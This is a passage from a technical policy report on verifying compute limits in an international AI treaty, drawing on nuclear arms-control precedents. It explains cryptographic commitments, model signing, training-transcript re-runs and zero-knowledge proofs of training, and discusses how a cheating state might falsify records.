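A mismatch also needs interpretation. South Africa's uranium balance did not add up, apparently for innocent reasons, much as a faulty meter might make a data centre's figures disagree. Its government helped to explain the gap, whereas North Korea's did not help to explain the mismatch in its own declaration. Even when a mismatch is conclusive, other states must decide how to respond, and in 1993 they did not agree on what to do about North Korea. New START failed over Ukraine even though its inspections worked.

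### What training does not leave behind

Training leaves no physical record equivalent to calcium-41. A chip that has performed 10^21 multiplications keeps no count of them that an inspector could read a year later. Wear might indicate heavy use, but it would not show whether the chip was used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. DePue's search found traces of the chip type in Chinese models' weights, but no comparable trace records the number of training tokens.

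A measurement accurate to within 10 per cent would be good enough for many cases. The cheating developer in the invented treaty used two and a half times the compute it declared, so even a measurement that was wrong by a third would expose it. But no known way of examining a finished model gives a reliable total for the compute used to train it. A verifier therefore has to measure during the run, or rely on records that someone made at the time and could not change afterwards. In this respect, counting warheads is a better precedent for an AI treaty than reconstructing a reactor's history.

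Copying also makes declarations about AI models harder to verify. Inspectors could weigh the uranium when South Africa melted down its bombs, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have another copy on a few disks elsewhere. A treaty that limits training partly avoids this problem, because copying a model doesn't require another training run. But, as Daley noted, discovery after training comes too late to serve as a warning. Developers can copy a checkpoint from one site to another, which makes it easier to split a run between buildings and declare only one building.

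### Baker's case that AI could become manageable

Baker accepts that an AI treaty would be hard to verify but argues that, with preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. The argument covers training on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in checks. Inspectors would confirm that the checks were present and that nobody had tampered with them.

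One difficulty is secrecy, because a state might have to reveal where its data centres are. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, though, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker thinks inspections could protect the code and data on the chips if engineers develop secure methods. Without such methods, inspecting a training run is not comparable to counting covered warheads on a missile, because the run's files reveal far more than the number of warheads does.

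Baker also expects inspections to have a direct cost similar to, or lower than, what states already accept for nuclear material. This rough estimate depends on the rules applying only to large-scale computing in data centres and on ordinary consumer chips not offering a way round them. It excludes the cost of redesigning the chips, and Baker says only that research could in theory keep that cost low enough.

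The nuclear record gives some support to this optimism. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for nuclear material, for missiles or for test bans. However, there were few known attempts to cheat, and a successful one might still be undetected. Earlier IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while subject to these inspections, which persuaded governments to give inspectors more power.

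Baker advises starting with a limited system whose gaps states can close quickly once they want to. The IAEA began with research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A first AI agreement could similarly cover a few declared data centres. A secret training run elsewhere would still be possible, but both sides could test the equipment and learn what errors to expect from a data centre that follows the rules. Nuclear inspectors had decades to do this, but inspectors under an AI treaty might have much less time.

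## Signed files, time stamps and cryptographic commitments

A verifier that did not watch a training run depends on records made at the time. Without further safeguards, a developer could write those records months later, once it knew what its rival suspected. Cryptographic tools that software companies already use can prevent this.

### Fixing a file without showing it

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character changes the hash completely. With a sound hash function, nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find two different files with the same hash. If China holds the hash of an American scheduler log and the United States later hands over the log, China can hash that log and check whether the two hashes match.

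To sign a file digitally, the developer uses a key it keeps private to calculate a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this exact file was signed with the private key. The signature doesn't show who used the key or whether they did so willingly. A government can order an executive to sign a false declaration, and the signature will still be valid.

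A time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. The developer sends the file's hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The internet standard *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) allows the authority to be an independent third party or part of the organisation whose files it stamps. A stamp from an authority in the developer's country would give a rival state little assurance, because the government could order the authority to backdate it. The rival can instead receive the hash directly and record the date itself.

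A large run may leave a million files, and a hash tree covers them all with one hash. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a particular file was included, the developer hands over that file and 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the verifier can use them to recalculate the root from the file without seeing any other file. An archive therefore needs a time stamp only for the root, as Gondrom (2007) explains in *ERS*.

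A plain hash gives away a record that is easy to guess. If the record is just the number of chips in a building, a rival can hash every number up to 100,000 in less than a second and see which one matches. The prover therefore adds a long random value and keeps it secret:

c = H(record, random value)

H is the hash function, and c is the commitment the prover hands over. To open the commitment later, the prover reveals the record and the random value, and the verifier recalculates c. A match shows that the record has not changed since the verifier received c, but not that the record was accurate in the first place.

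### What current signing tools certify

Developers can already sign their models in a standard way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program lists the hash of every file in the model, such as the weights and the tokenizer, and signs the whole list. The format builds on one from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which ties a claim to particular files by their hashes. The program then puts the claim and the signature in a single file, as described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

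Anyone who downloads the model can check that it came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Between treaty partners, this check would help confirm that the model an inspector tests is the one the developer declared. It wouldn't help establish how much compute the developer used to train it. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add fields for training data and hardware, but if the developer fills them in, the signed entries will still be the developer's own claims.

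SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is closer to a training record because it covers how a company built a piece of software. At its first level, a build record only has to exist. At the second level, the platform that runs the build has to generate and sign the record, so the people who ordered the build cannot write their own. The safeguards at this level only need to deter people who face legal or financial risk. The same kind of risk makes a developer's record believable to a domestic regulator. The third level keeps the signing key out of reach of the code the build runs.

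These levels protect an honest company from dishonest employees and from hackers, such as the intruders who inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software builds. They still depend on trust in the platform and whoever operates it, and a large AI developer may operate its own training platform. SLSA explicitly does not cover producers that intend harm, and it offers no remedy against them if their source code is closed. A developer that cheats on a treaty would usually both intend harm and keep its source code closed.

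### Telling the story before the questions

A commitment is more useful to a rival than a signature because the prover has to fix its account before it knows which part the verifier will challenge or what the verifier has learned from other sources. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the verifier holds only signed hashes while the prover keeps the files. The verifier later picks files at random, and the prover has to produce them for checking in a secure room.

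*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to commit in advance. Tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it learned from a particular document. The paper's system, built for the smaller job of adapting an existing model, therefore commits to the data sources, their processing and their licences before the work begins.

Suppose the invented treaty requires a commitment every evening of the 87-day run. Each one covers that day's scheduler log, data batches, settings and checkpoint, and the previous evening's commitment. The cheating developer processes about 5.7×10^11 tokens a day but has to report 2.3×10^11. It has to commit to a false log on the first evening, and every later log has to agree with it. If 3,000 chips fail on day 31, that day's false log has to show a smaller failure that would have slowed the declared run by the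 same amount.

The developer also has to prepare for questions nobody has asked yet. If a satellite reveals the second building on day 60, a developer without commitments could then fabricate two months of logs showing that the chips there were answering customers' questions. With commitments, it can use that excuse only if it has been committing to such logs since day 1.

Suppose the team that writes the false logs makes a visible mistake on 5 of the 87 days. If the verifier opens 10 days at random, it has about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of those 5. Opening 30 days raises the chance to about 89 per cent. If the developer knew in advance which 10 days the verifier would choose, it would need to avoid mistakes only on those days.

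A well-organised government might falsify its logs without making mistakes. Software could divide the true token and chip figures by 2.5 during the run and commit to the results each evening. The verifier could then open all 87 logs and find nothing wrong. Re-running the recorded steps would not reproduce the checkpoints, but a verifier that only reads the files would miss this.

Commitments work best against a cover-up that begins after the breach. Suppose the developer honestly logged 50,000 chips every evening and passed the cap after 58 days, and its government found out only at the end. The rival would already hold commitments to the true logs, which the government could refuse to open but could not replace. If a third of state-backed breaches were like this, the share of state-backed cheats that could produce a clean record would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. A rival that started out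 70 per cent confident of compliance would be 79 per cent confident after a clean record, instead of 71. That is a useful gain from a measure that requires so little effort, but it is probably not enough to support a treaty by itself.

The gain disappears if the prover can refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the file, without consequences. A treaty would have to count both as failed checks and forbid the developer from deleting files it has committed to. Storing 87 daily checkpoints of the model in the example would take several hundred terabytes, a minor expense for a company running 20,000 chips.

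### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

Arms control researchers have worked out in detail how a state could commit to a secret declaration. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, began with warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, then applied the idea to all of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites. The United States had asked for a full declaration at the start of talks, which North Korea could reasonably fear would become a list of targets if the talks failed. The escrow would work as follows:

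1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with points less than two kilometres apart. This makes 151,200 points, each with its own place in a hash tree.
2. It prepares a commitment for every point. Perhaps 100 to 200 points contain a site and the rest are empty, but the random values make them all look alike.
3. The commitment for a site has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of site, its location and its status. It also contains the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium there. Each commitment includes a random number from the American side, which proves that North Korea did not prepare it earlier.
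4. North Korea hands over the root of the tree, which is short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper.
5. As talks progress, it opens one site at a time. Inspectors confirm that the site belongs to the tree, visit it, compare what they find with the declaration and tag the items.
6. If the United States suspects a site that North Korea has not revealed, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that point. If the declaration includes the site, inspectors can wait and visit it later. If the point is empty, they carry out a special inspection.

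North Korea could also repeat the declaration at intervals, with each signed commitment covering the one before, so that it could not later disown any part of the series.

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might want to choose the order in which it opens sites, starting with those the Americans already know about. Accurate answers about those sites would be weak evidence about the others. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), proposes a solution for missile silos. A public random number generator would select which silos a state has to show empty, and satellites would photograph them. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a secret inventory complies with the treaty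 without revealing its contents.

The last step of the escrow still depends on access. A cryptographic commitment would have left less room for argument about what North Korea's declaration had omitted, but it could not have made the country readmit inspectors in 1993.

### What carries over to data centres

The map would also work well for data centres. A grid of the same spacing over China would have about 8 million points, and their hashes would fit on a cheap memory stick. The outer layer at each point could record whether there is a large data centre, and deeper layers could hold its chips' serial numbers and its daily logs. A state would then reveal sensitive details only about the sites its rival challenged, which eases the transparency–security tradeoff.

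The map also helps expose omissions. If the rival learns of the undeclared second building in the invented cheat and sends its coordinates, the prover has to open that point on the map, which either lists the 30,000 chips there or is empty. An empty point would be a specific false statement that an inspector could disprove by entering the building. But the rival has to suspect the building first, and commitments would not help it do so.

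The warhead inventories carry over less well to AI training. When a state opens its commitment for a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, but the log is still the only evidence of what the chips computed. The North Korean plan also relies on a freeze, in which the state agrees not to move weapons between sites and satellites are used to check for movement. A developer can move a checkpoint or an entire job through a cable, which satellites cannot detect. Commitments about training would therefore have to be far more frequent than those about warheads, and the verifier would need some other evidence to compare them with.

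### How long a commitment has to hold

New START lasted 15 years, and inspectors in South Africa used records almost that old. Someone may find a way to break the cryptography in that time.

If a signature scheme fails, anyone can sign in the developer's name. The developer could then dismiss a genuine old log as a forgery, and its rival could forge an incriminating one. The parties can reduce this risk by publishing each commitment. In 1995, the American company Surety began printing hashes in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, where anyone can check them without relying on a signature.

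If a hash function fails, the prover could write an honest-looking record and a true one with the same hash, hand over the hash and decide later which record to show. Finding such a pair by trial and error is infeasible for a 256-bit hash, since it takes about 2^128 attempts, but a mathematical shortcut could make it possible. A shortcut found after the prover has committed usually doesn't help, because the prover needed both records beforehand. To replace a record it has already committed to, the prover would have to find another with the same hash, which takes about 2^256 attempts by trial and error.

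However, a state may know how to attack a hash function before anyone else does. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, spying software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used a Microsoft certificate forged with an unpublished attack on an old hash function.

This problem became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography that internet security depends on. Because the flaws are mathematical, they are as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had likewise said on 2 December that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic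 on X*, understands that the outside experts who know more have had to promise secrecy.

The American government therefore knows which algorithms are weak, and the Chinese government may not. If the two countries already had a treaty based on cryptographic commitments, a Chinese verifier could not tell whether an American record used a weak algorithm. American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese records, since Chinese laboratories may have discovered other weaknesses. Two rivals can safely use the same algorithm only if neither suspects the other can break it.

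Archivists' standard way to keep an old time stamp valid is to obtain a new stamp that covers it before the old method becomes unsafe. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the internet standard for this, distinguishes two cases. If only the signature scheme is ageing, the archive hashes the old stamp and has it stamped again with a newer scheme. If the hash function is ageing, the archive has to hash all the original files again with a new function, which is impossible for any file the developer has deleted.

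Signatures and time stamps have to be renewed before someone breaks the cryptography behind them, and the date of the break may be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates on which they discovered the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot work out how long anyone has been able to exploit them. A cautious verifier would renew everything immediately and give less weight to old signatures that it had not recorded itself at the time.

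The replacements are post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers developed to withstand a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their discoveries do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to the new algorithms in the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), which issues those standards, remains confident in them. A presidential order from June gives the most important US government systems until 2031 to switch their signatures. The new signatures are larger, at a few kilobytes each, but the size hardly matters for a developer that sends one a day.

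Post-quantum algorithms are also less tested. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the government's advice surprising because the algorithms are all relatively new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means being able to replace an algorithm quickly rather than trusting any one.

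A treaty can avoid relying on a single algorithm. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a hash function it trusts and that the parties combine the two. If the prover records both hashes side by side, it can swap a file only by defeating both functions at once. However, a leak in either function would still reveal information about the file, so they recommend more elaborate combinations that stay secure as long as at least one function does. The parties could also require two signatures on every commitment, one from an established scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme.

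Training records also have to stay secret over time. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. A state that gave its rival encrypted training records would be handing over the complete files, which the rival could store until it was able to decrypt them. A 256-bit commitment is far too short to contain a data manifest or a model's weights, so the rival could not recover them from it even by completely breaking the hash function. The low-trust draft therefore keeps the prover's confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the monitored facility and sends out only hashes and the agreed results.

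## Training transcripts that can be re-run or proved

A government can commit to falsified training logs every evening and later reveal all of them without exposing a contradiction. Checkpoints are harder to fake because each one is the result of a calculation that anyone with the previous checkpoint, the data and the settings can repeat and check. The checkpoints, data and settings together make up the training transcript.

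### Repeating random parts of a run

A verifier can test a transcript in four steps:

1. During the run, the prover commits to each checkpoint and to the data and settings it has used since the previous one. The stretch between two checkpoints is called a segment.
2. Once the verifier holds the commitments, it picks some segments at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for those segments. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and trains on the recorded data.
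4. The verifier compares the result with the recorded checkpoint at the end of the segment.

In the hypothetical case of cheating, the developer falsifies each day's log by listing only two-fifths of the tokens the model processed. Training on only the listed tokens would produce a clearly different checkpoint, so re-running any one day would reveal the cheating.

A more careful developer might falsify only some segments. Let f be the fraction that are false and n the number the verifier picks. One random pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so

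chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 5 per cent and n = 60, this again gives about 95 per cent. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so spot checks on long runs need little compute if the segments are short. With a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the 87-day run would have 8,352 segments, and re-running 60 of them would take about 0.7 per cent of the original compute.

Storing that many checkpoints would take tens of petabytes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a way to store fewer. The verifier chooses a long segment, the prover re-runs it on its own machines while saving checkpoints more often, and the verifier then picks among those checkpoints.

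If only one of the 8,352 segments is false, 60 random picks will find it less than 1 per cent of the time. But a developer that wants to break a compute cap can't easily limit its cheating to a few segments. To exceed 10^26 FLOP while falsifying only 5 per cent of the segments, it would have to put more than 14 times the declared compute into each false one.

### Why an honest re-run differs slightly

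Even if a developer honestly repeats a training run with the same data and settings, the final weights will usually differ slightly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A training chip splits each long sum among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order each time. When this changes a sum, every later step starts from slightly different numbers.

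The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Let V be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W the recorded checkpoint at its end and Ŵ the result of the re-run. The error is

‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ average of ‖Ŵ − V‖ and ‖W − V‖

where the bars mean the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. If the recorded run and the re-run each moved 10 units from V and finished 0.5 apart, the error is 5 per cent. A tolerance below the normal variation would lead the verifier to accuse honest developers, while a generous one would leave room to cheat.

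Engineers can instead force the chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100s by 1.6 per cent on texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent on texts of 8,192. The largest runs often also split each layer among the chips in a server, and the existing fixed-order settings reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

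An exact match also requires the same type of chip, because different chips round numbers differently. A Chinese verifier might need American chips that export rules keep out of China, and an American verifier might need Huawei chips. Even a comparison that allows small differences requires hardware that can reproduce the run closely.

Faulty chips can also give wrong results without any warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies of large data centres that found about one of these silent errors for every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the declared run of 41.8 million chip-hours would contain roughly 400 to 4,000 errors, and between 3 and 24 of 60 randomly chosen 15-minute segments would contain at least one. If the verifier insisted on exact matches, it would have to investigate each of those segments, and a cheating state could blame its own changes on faulty chips.

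### From ownership disputes to treaty checks

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021, under the name Proof-of-Learning, for disputes over who owns a model. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the claimant hands over a transcript and the verifier retrains between selected checkpoints. The method was meant to stop only forgers who use less computation than the original training took. That limit is reasonable for thieves, who would gain little by using more, but a state hiding a treaty breach might be willing to use more. Other researchers later showed that spoofed proofs could pass the original checks.

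In 2023, Shavit adapted the idea to rules on large training runs in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" He defined the Proof-of-Training-Transcript problem, which is to show that the data, code and settings in a transcript produced a particular model, but he did not solve it. He then worked with Choi and Duvenaud on a slightly easier version, Proof-of-Training-Data, which leaves out the check on the settings. Their protocol has to work against any prover with feasible computing power, including one that uses more than the original run did.

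Re-running shows that the recorded training leads to the recorded checkpoints, but not that the model had no other training. If the cheating developer secretly trained on 3×10^13 tokens, then presented the resulting weights as the random starting point of a declared run on another 2×10^13, every declared segment would still re-run correctly.

Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the random seed from the data:

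seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the items in the dataset, and r is a short random number that the developer chooses so that it can repeat an experiment from a different start. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document changes both completely, so the developer cannot choose them to suit a model it already has.

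A developer could still start the transcript honestly and switch to the secretly trained model partway through. Only one segment would be false, so random re-runs would probably miss it. Choi and colleagues therefore add tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One test measures how far the weights moved, since a switch between two runs usually causes a sudden jump.

Another uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and the test calculates

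memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the recorded text

For genuine records, this figure tends to peak at the checkpoint right after the model processed the text and then decline slowly. If the prover invented the checkpoint or skipped the text, the peak is missing. The verifier has to run the model but not train it, and can sample 1 per cent of the data. These tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs.

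The main experiments used GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests exposed a switch between two runs, as well as artificial checkpoints placed between real ones. They could also distinguish a complete segment from one in which the prover had skipped 5 per cent of the data.

Undeclared data was harder to find because a verifier can't test a model's memory of text the verifier has never seen. When the researchers enlarged one segment by 50 per cent with text of the same kind, or by 5 per cent with computer code, the memorisation test found nothing. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection. This matters greatly in a dispute over copyright or a hidden backdoor, but less under a compute cap, because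 the invented developer would have to add two-thirds to its declared compute to reach the limit.

A more serious gap for current models is that the protocol's seed can be calculated only if all the data exists beforehand, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during training. A treaty that counted reinforcement learning would need another defence for that stage. Choi and colleagues tested no model larger than a billion parameters. They describe their methods as an opening proposal and do not prove that they would catch every forgery.

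Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the code in a transcript may be dishonest too. A program could appear to train a model while copying in weights that someone had prepared earlier and hidden in the data. They suggest requiring every update to have the form

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

A gradient, which the backward pass produces, indicates how each weight should change to reduce the error. The rule u is short and simple. The verifier can calculate the gradients with its own code, which leaves the prover fewer places to hide anything.

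### Checking on the trainer's own machines

Retraining requires the verifier to obtain suitable chips and do the work. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a method that moves most of this work to the trainer. Liu and Sharma want to make machine learning research easier to trust when one conference receives 60,000 submissions and reviewers cannot repeat the experiments. Their method would also suit a treaty, because it produces a certificate that a verifier can check without expensive chips or the private details of the training procedure.

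A program runs beside the training job and writes a signed record of every update, linked by a hash to the previous record. Before the update, it takes short fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimiser state (figures that the training software carries over from one update to the next). After the update, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state. Once it has both sets of fingerprints, it draws a random number to decide whether to check the update. It checks about 1 per cent of updates, repeating each from a saved copy and comparing the results.

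If the trainer falsifies k updates and every challenge to a false update exposes it, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 63 per cent for 100 false updates and 99 per cent for 500, which is half a per cent of a run with 100,000 updates. The trainer can't hide a failed challenge by abandoning the run and starting again, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

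The program also has to make sure nobody swaps the weights between one update and the next. Recording all the weights each time would be far too slow, so Liu and Sharma use a "sketch", in which the program multiplies each row of weights by a fixed matrix with few columns and hashes the much shorter result.

For a row of two weights, (3, 5), and a matrix with the single column (0.6, 0.8), the sketch is 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. Changing the second weight to 6 would give 6.6, so the program would detect the change. Changing the row to (7, 2) would give 5.8 again, but that means altering both weights. In general, if the sketch keeps m numbers for each row, a change that leaves it the same has to alter more than m weights in that row. The program also checks individual weights at random, and these checks are more likely to catch a change that affects many weights.

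Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using one or two Nvidia chips. They altered weights at random and secretly replaced, added or removed training text. When 1 per cent of updates were challenged, the system caught nearly every change to the data that was large enough to poison a model (plant unwanted behaviour in it). It also caught added text, which Choi and colleagues' statistical tests did not reliably catch.

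They then attacked their own sketch. Starting from an honestly trained model, they used optimisation to change its behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its sketch as close as possible to the original. In the results they present, the check still detected every altered model.

For the 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same overhead applied to the invented run, 87 days would become as many as 104. Rivals in a race might resent the delay, but it is bearable for the sake of a treaty. The overhead might not stay that low, because the invented model is about 250 times as large and runs on 20,000 chips.

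All of this depends on the program that draws the random numbers and signs the records. In the practical version, the program runs on the trainer's own computer and is protected only by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that the trainer cannot extract its secrets or change what it does. Liu and Sharma state as an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the certificate.

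That may be true of a researcher seeking a place on a public leaderboard, but probably not of a state. The program relies on white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a secret key in software that the attacker fully controls. Cryptographers broke the first published design for protecting a standard cipher this way within about two years. An intelligence agency could study the program for months on machines it owns. Once it had the key, it could sign a record of training that never took place, and the rival would see nothing wrong with it.

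Liu and Sharma's formal proofs use a stronger arrangement, in which the program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software produces a mathematical proof that it executed the program correctly. The arrangement would remove the need for obfuscation, but it is slower, and the figure of 1.19 doesn't apply to it. If the states had hardware they both trusted, they could also run the program on that. In either case, they would have to agree on who writes the program, since it has access to the developer's weights.

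### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it followed its declared training procedure without revealing its data or weights. The verifier would check the proof mathematically and would not have to trust a chip maker or repeat any of the training.

The method works because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it. Multiplying two square matrices A and B with n rows takes about n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

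A × (B × r) = C × r

This test takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 16,384, the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it takes around 5,500 times less work than redoing the multiplication. If C is wrong, the test will almost certainly catch the error. Zero-knowledge systems use related shortcuts while keeping the matrices hidden. The prover writes the whole computation as a set of equations, commits to the numbers in them and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

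The shortcut needs exact arithmetic, but training chips round their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that existing systems therefore first convert the model to exact arithmetic, so the calculation they prove is slightly different from the one the chips performed.

Producing a proof also takes a great deal of computation and memory, though checking it takes seconds or less. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the computation, often using numbers of up to 256 bits where AI chips use 8 or 16. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and a chip with 80 gigabytes can do this only by processing one layer at a time.

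Progress has nevertheless been quick. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for networks with tens of millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that can combine proofs of many successive updates. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each update of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

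VeriLoRA, published in 2026, handles language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving each training step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for their system but don't give the model's size. If a developer using their system includes a forbidden sample, skips an update or changes a setting, the proof fails. Both systems cover only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed, so they provide no evidence of how the developer trained the original model.

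If proving took 1,000 times as long as training, the invented developer's 20,000 chips would need about 240 years to prove every step of their 87-day run. That estimate is optimistic, because full training changes all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 500,000 times, which would mean more than 100,000 years.

To avoid this computation, a developer can prove something about the finished model instead. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, whereas earlier protocols prove the entire training process. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before an auditor chooses test texts, then proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion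 parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

A longer training run doesn't make Liang and colleagues' proof harder to produce, because the proof doesn't cover the training. For the same reason, the cheating developer's model would pass as easily as an honest developer's. Such proofs could be valuable for a treaty about what models can do, since a state could show a rival test results without revealing the weights, but they don't help verify a compute cap.

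Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly chosen parts of the run. The developer commits to the data, the settings and the starting weights, trains with additions in a fixed order, and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. When challenged, it repeats a step and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct under the chips' own rounding rules. If 1 per cent of the entries in a set of results are wrong, the detection formula gives a 1 in 10^20 chance that checking 4,605 entries will find none of the wrong ones.

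By one estimate, a proof covering all layers of one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. A mix of 10 such proofs and thousands of smaller ones would add about a third of a per cent to a $100 million training budget. The changes to training itself would add another 2 to 10 per cent.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce it |
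|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One update in full training | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled entries from one step of full training | 405 billion parameters, estimated | 7 hours on 1,024 chips |

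The design can also be used to verify a compute cap, because each proof can include a running total of FLOP and show that the total is still below the limit. If a developer trains on α times the declared data, a fraction 1 − 1/α of its training steps use data missing from the commitment, so Q random checks of the inputs catch the cheating with probability 1 − α^(−Q). In the invented example of cheating, α is 2.5, so five checks would catch it about 99 per cent of the time.

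No one has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and think a working demonstration would take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a language model with a million parameters, and failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet be used for DeepSeek's V3 and V4.

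The design also relies on network taps for an independent record of what passed between the machines, because a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never happened or leave some steps out of the published series.

Proving or re-running training can also expose trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the procedure private and publishing only its hash. Re-running exposes much more, since somebody has to load the data, code and checkpoints onto a machine that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* nevertheless makes re-running in isolated facilities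 its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative in case they mature. That order seems right, given how much computation the proofs now require.

### What a true transcript leaves open

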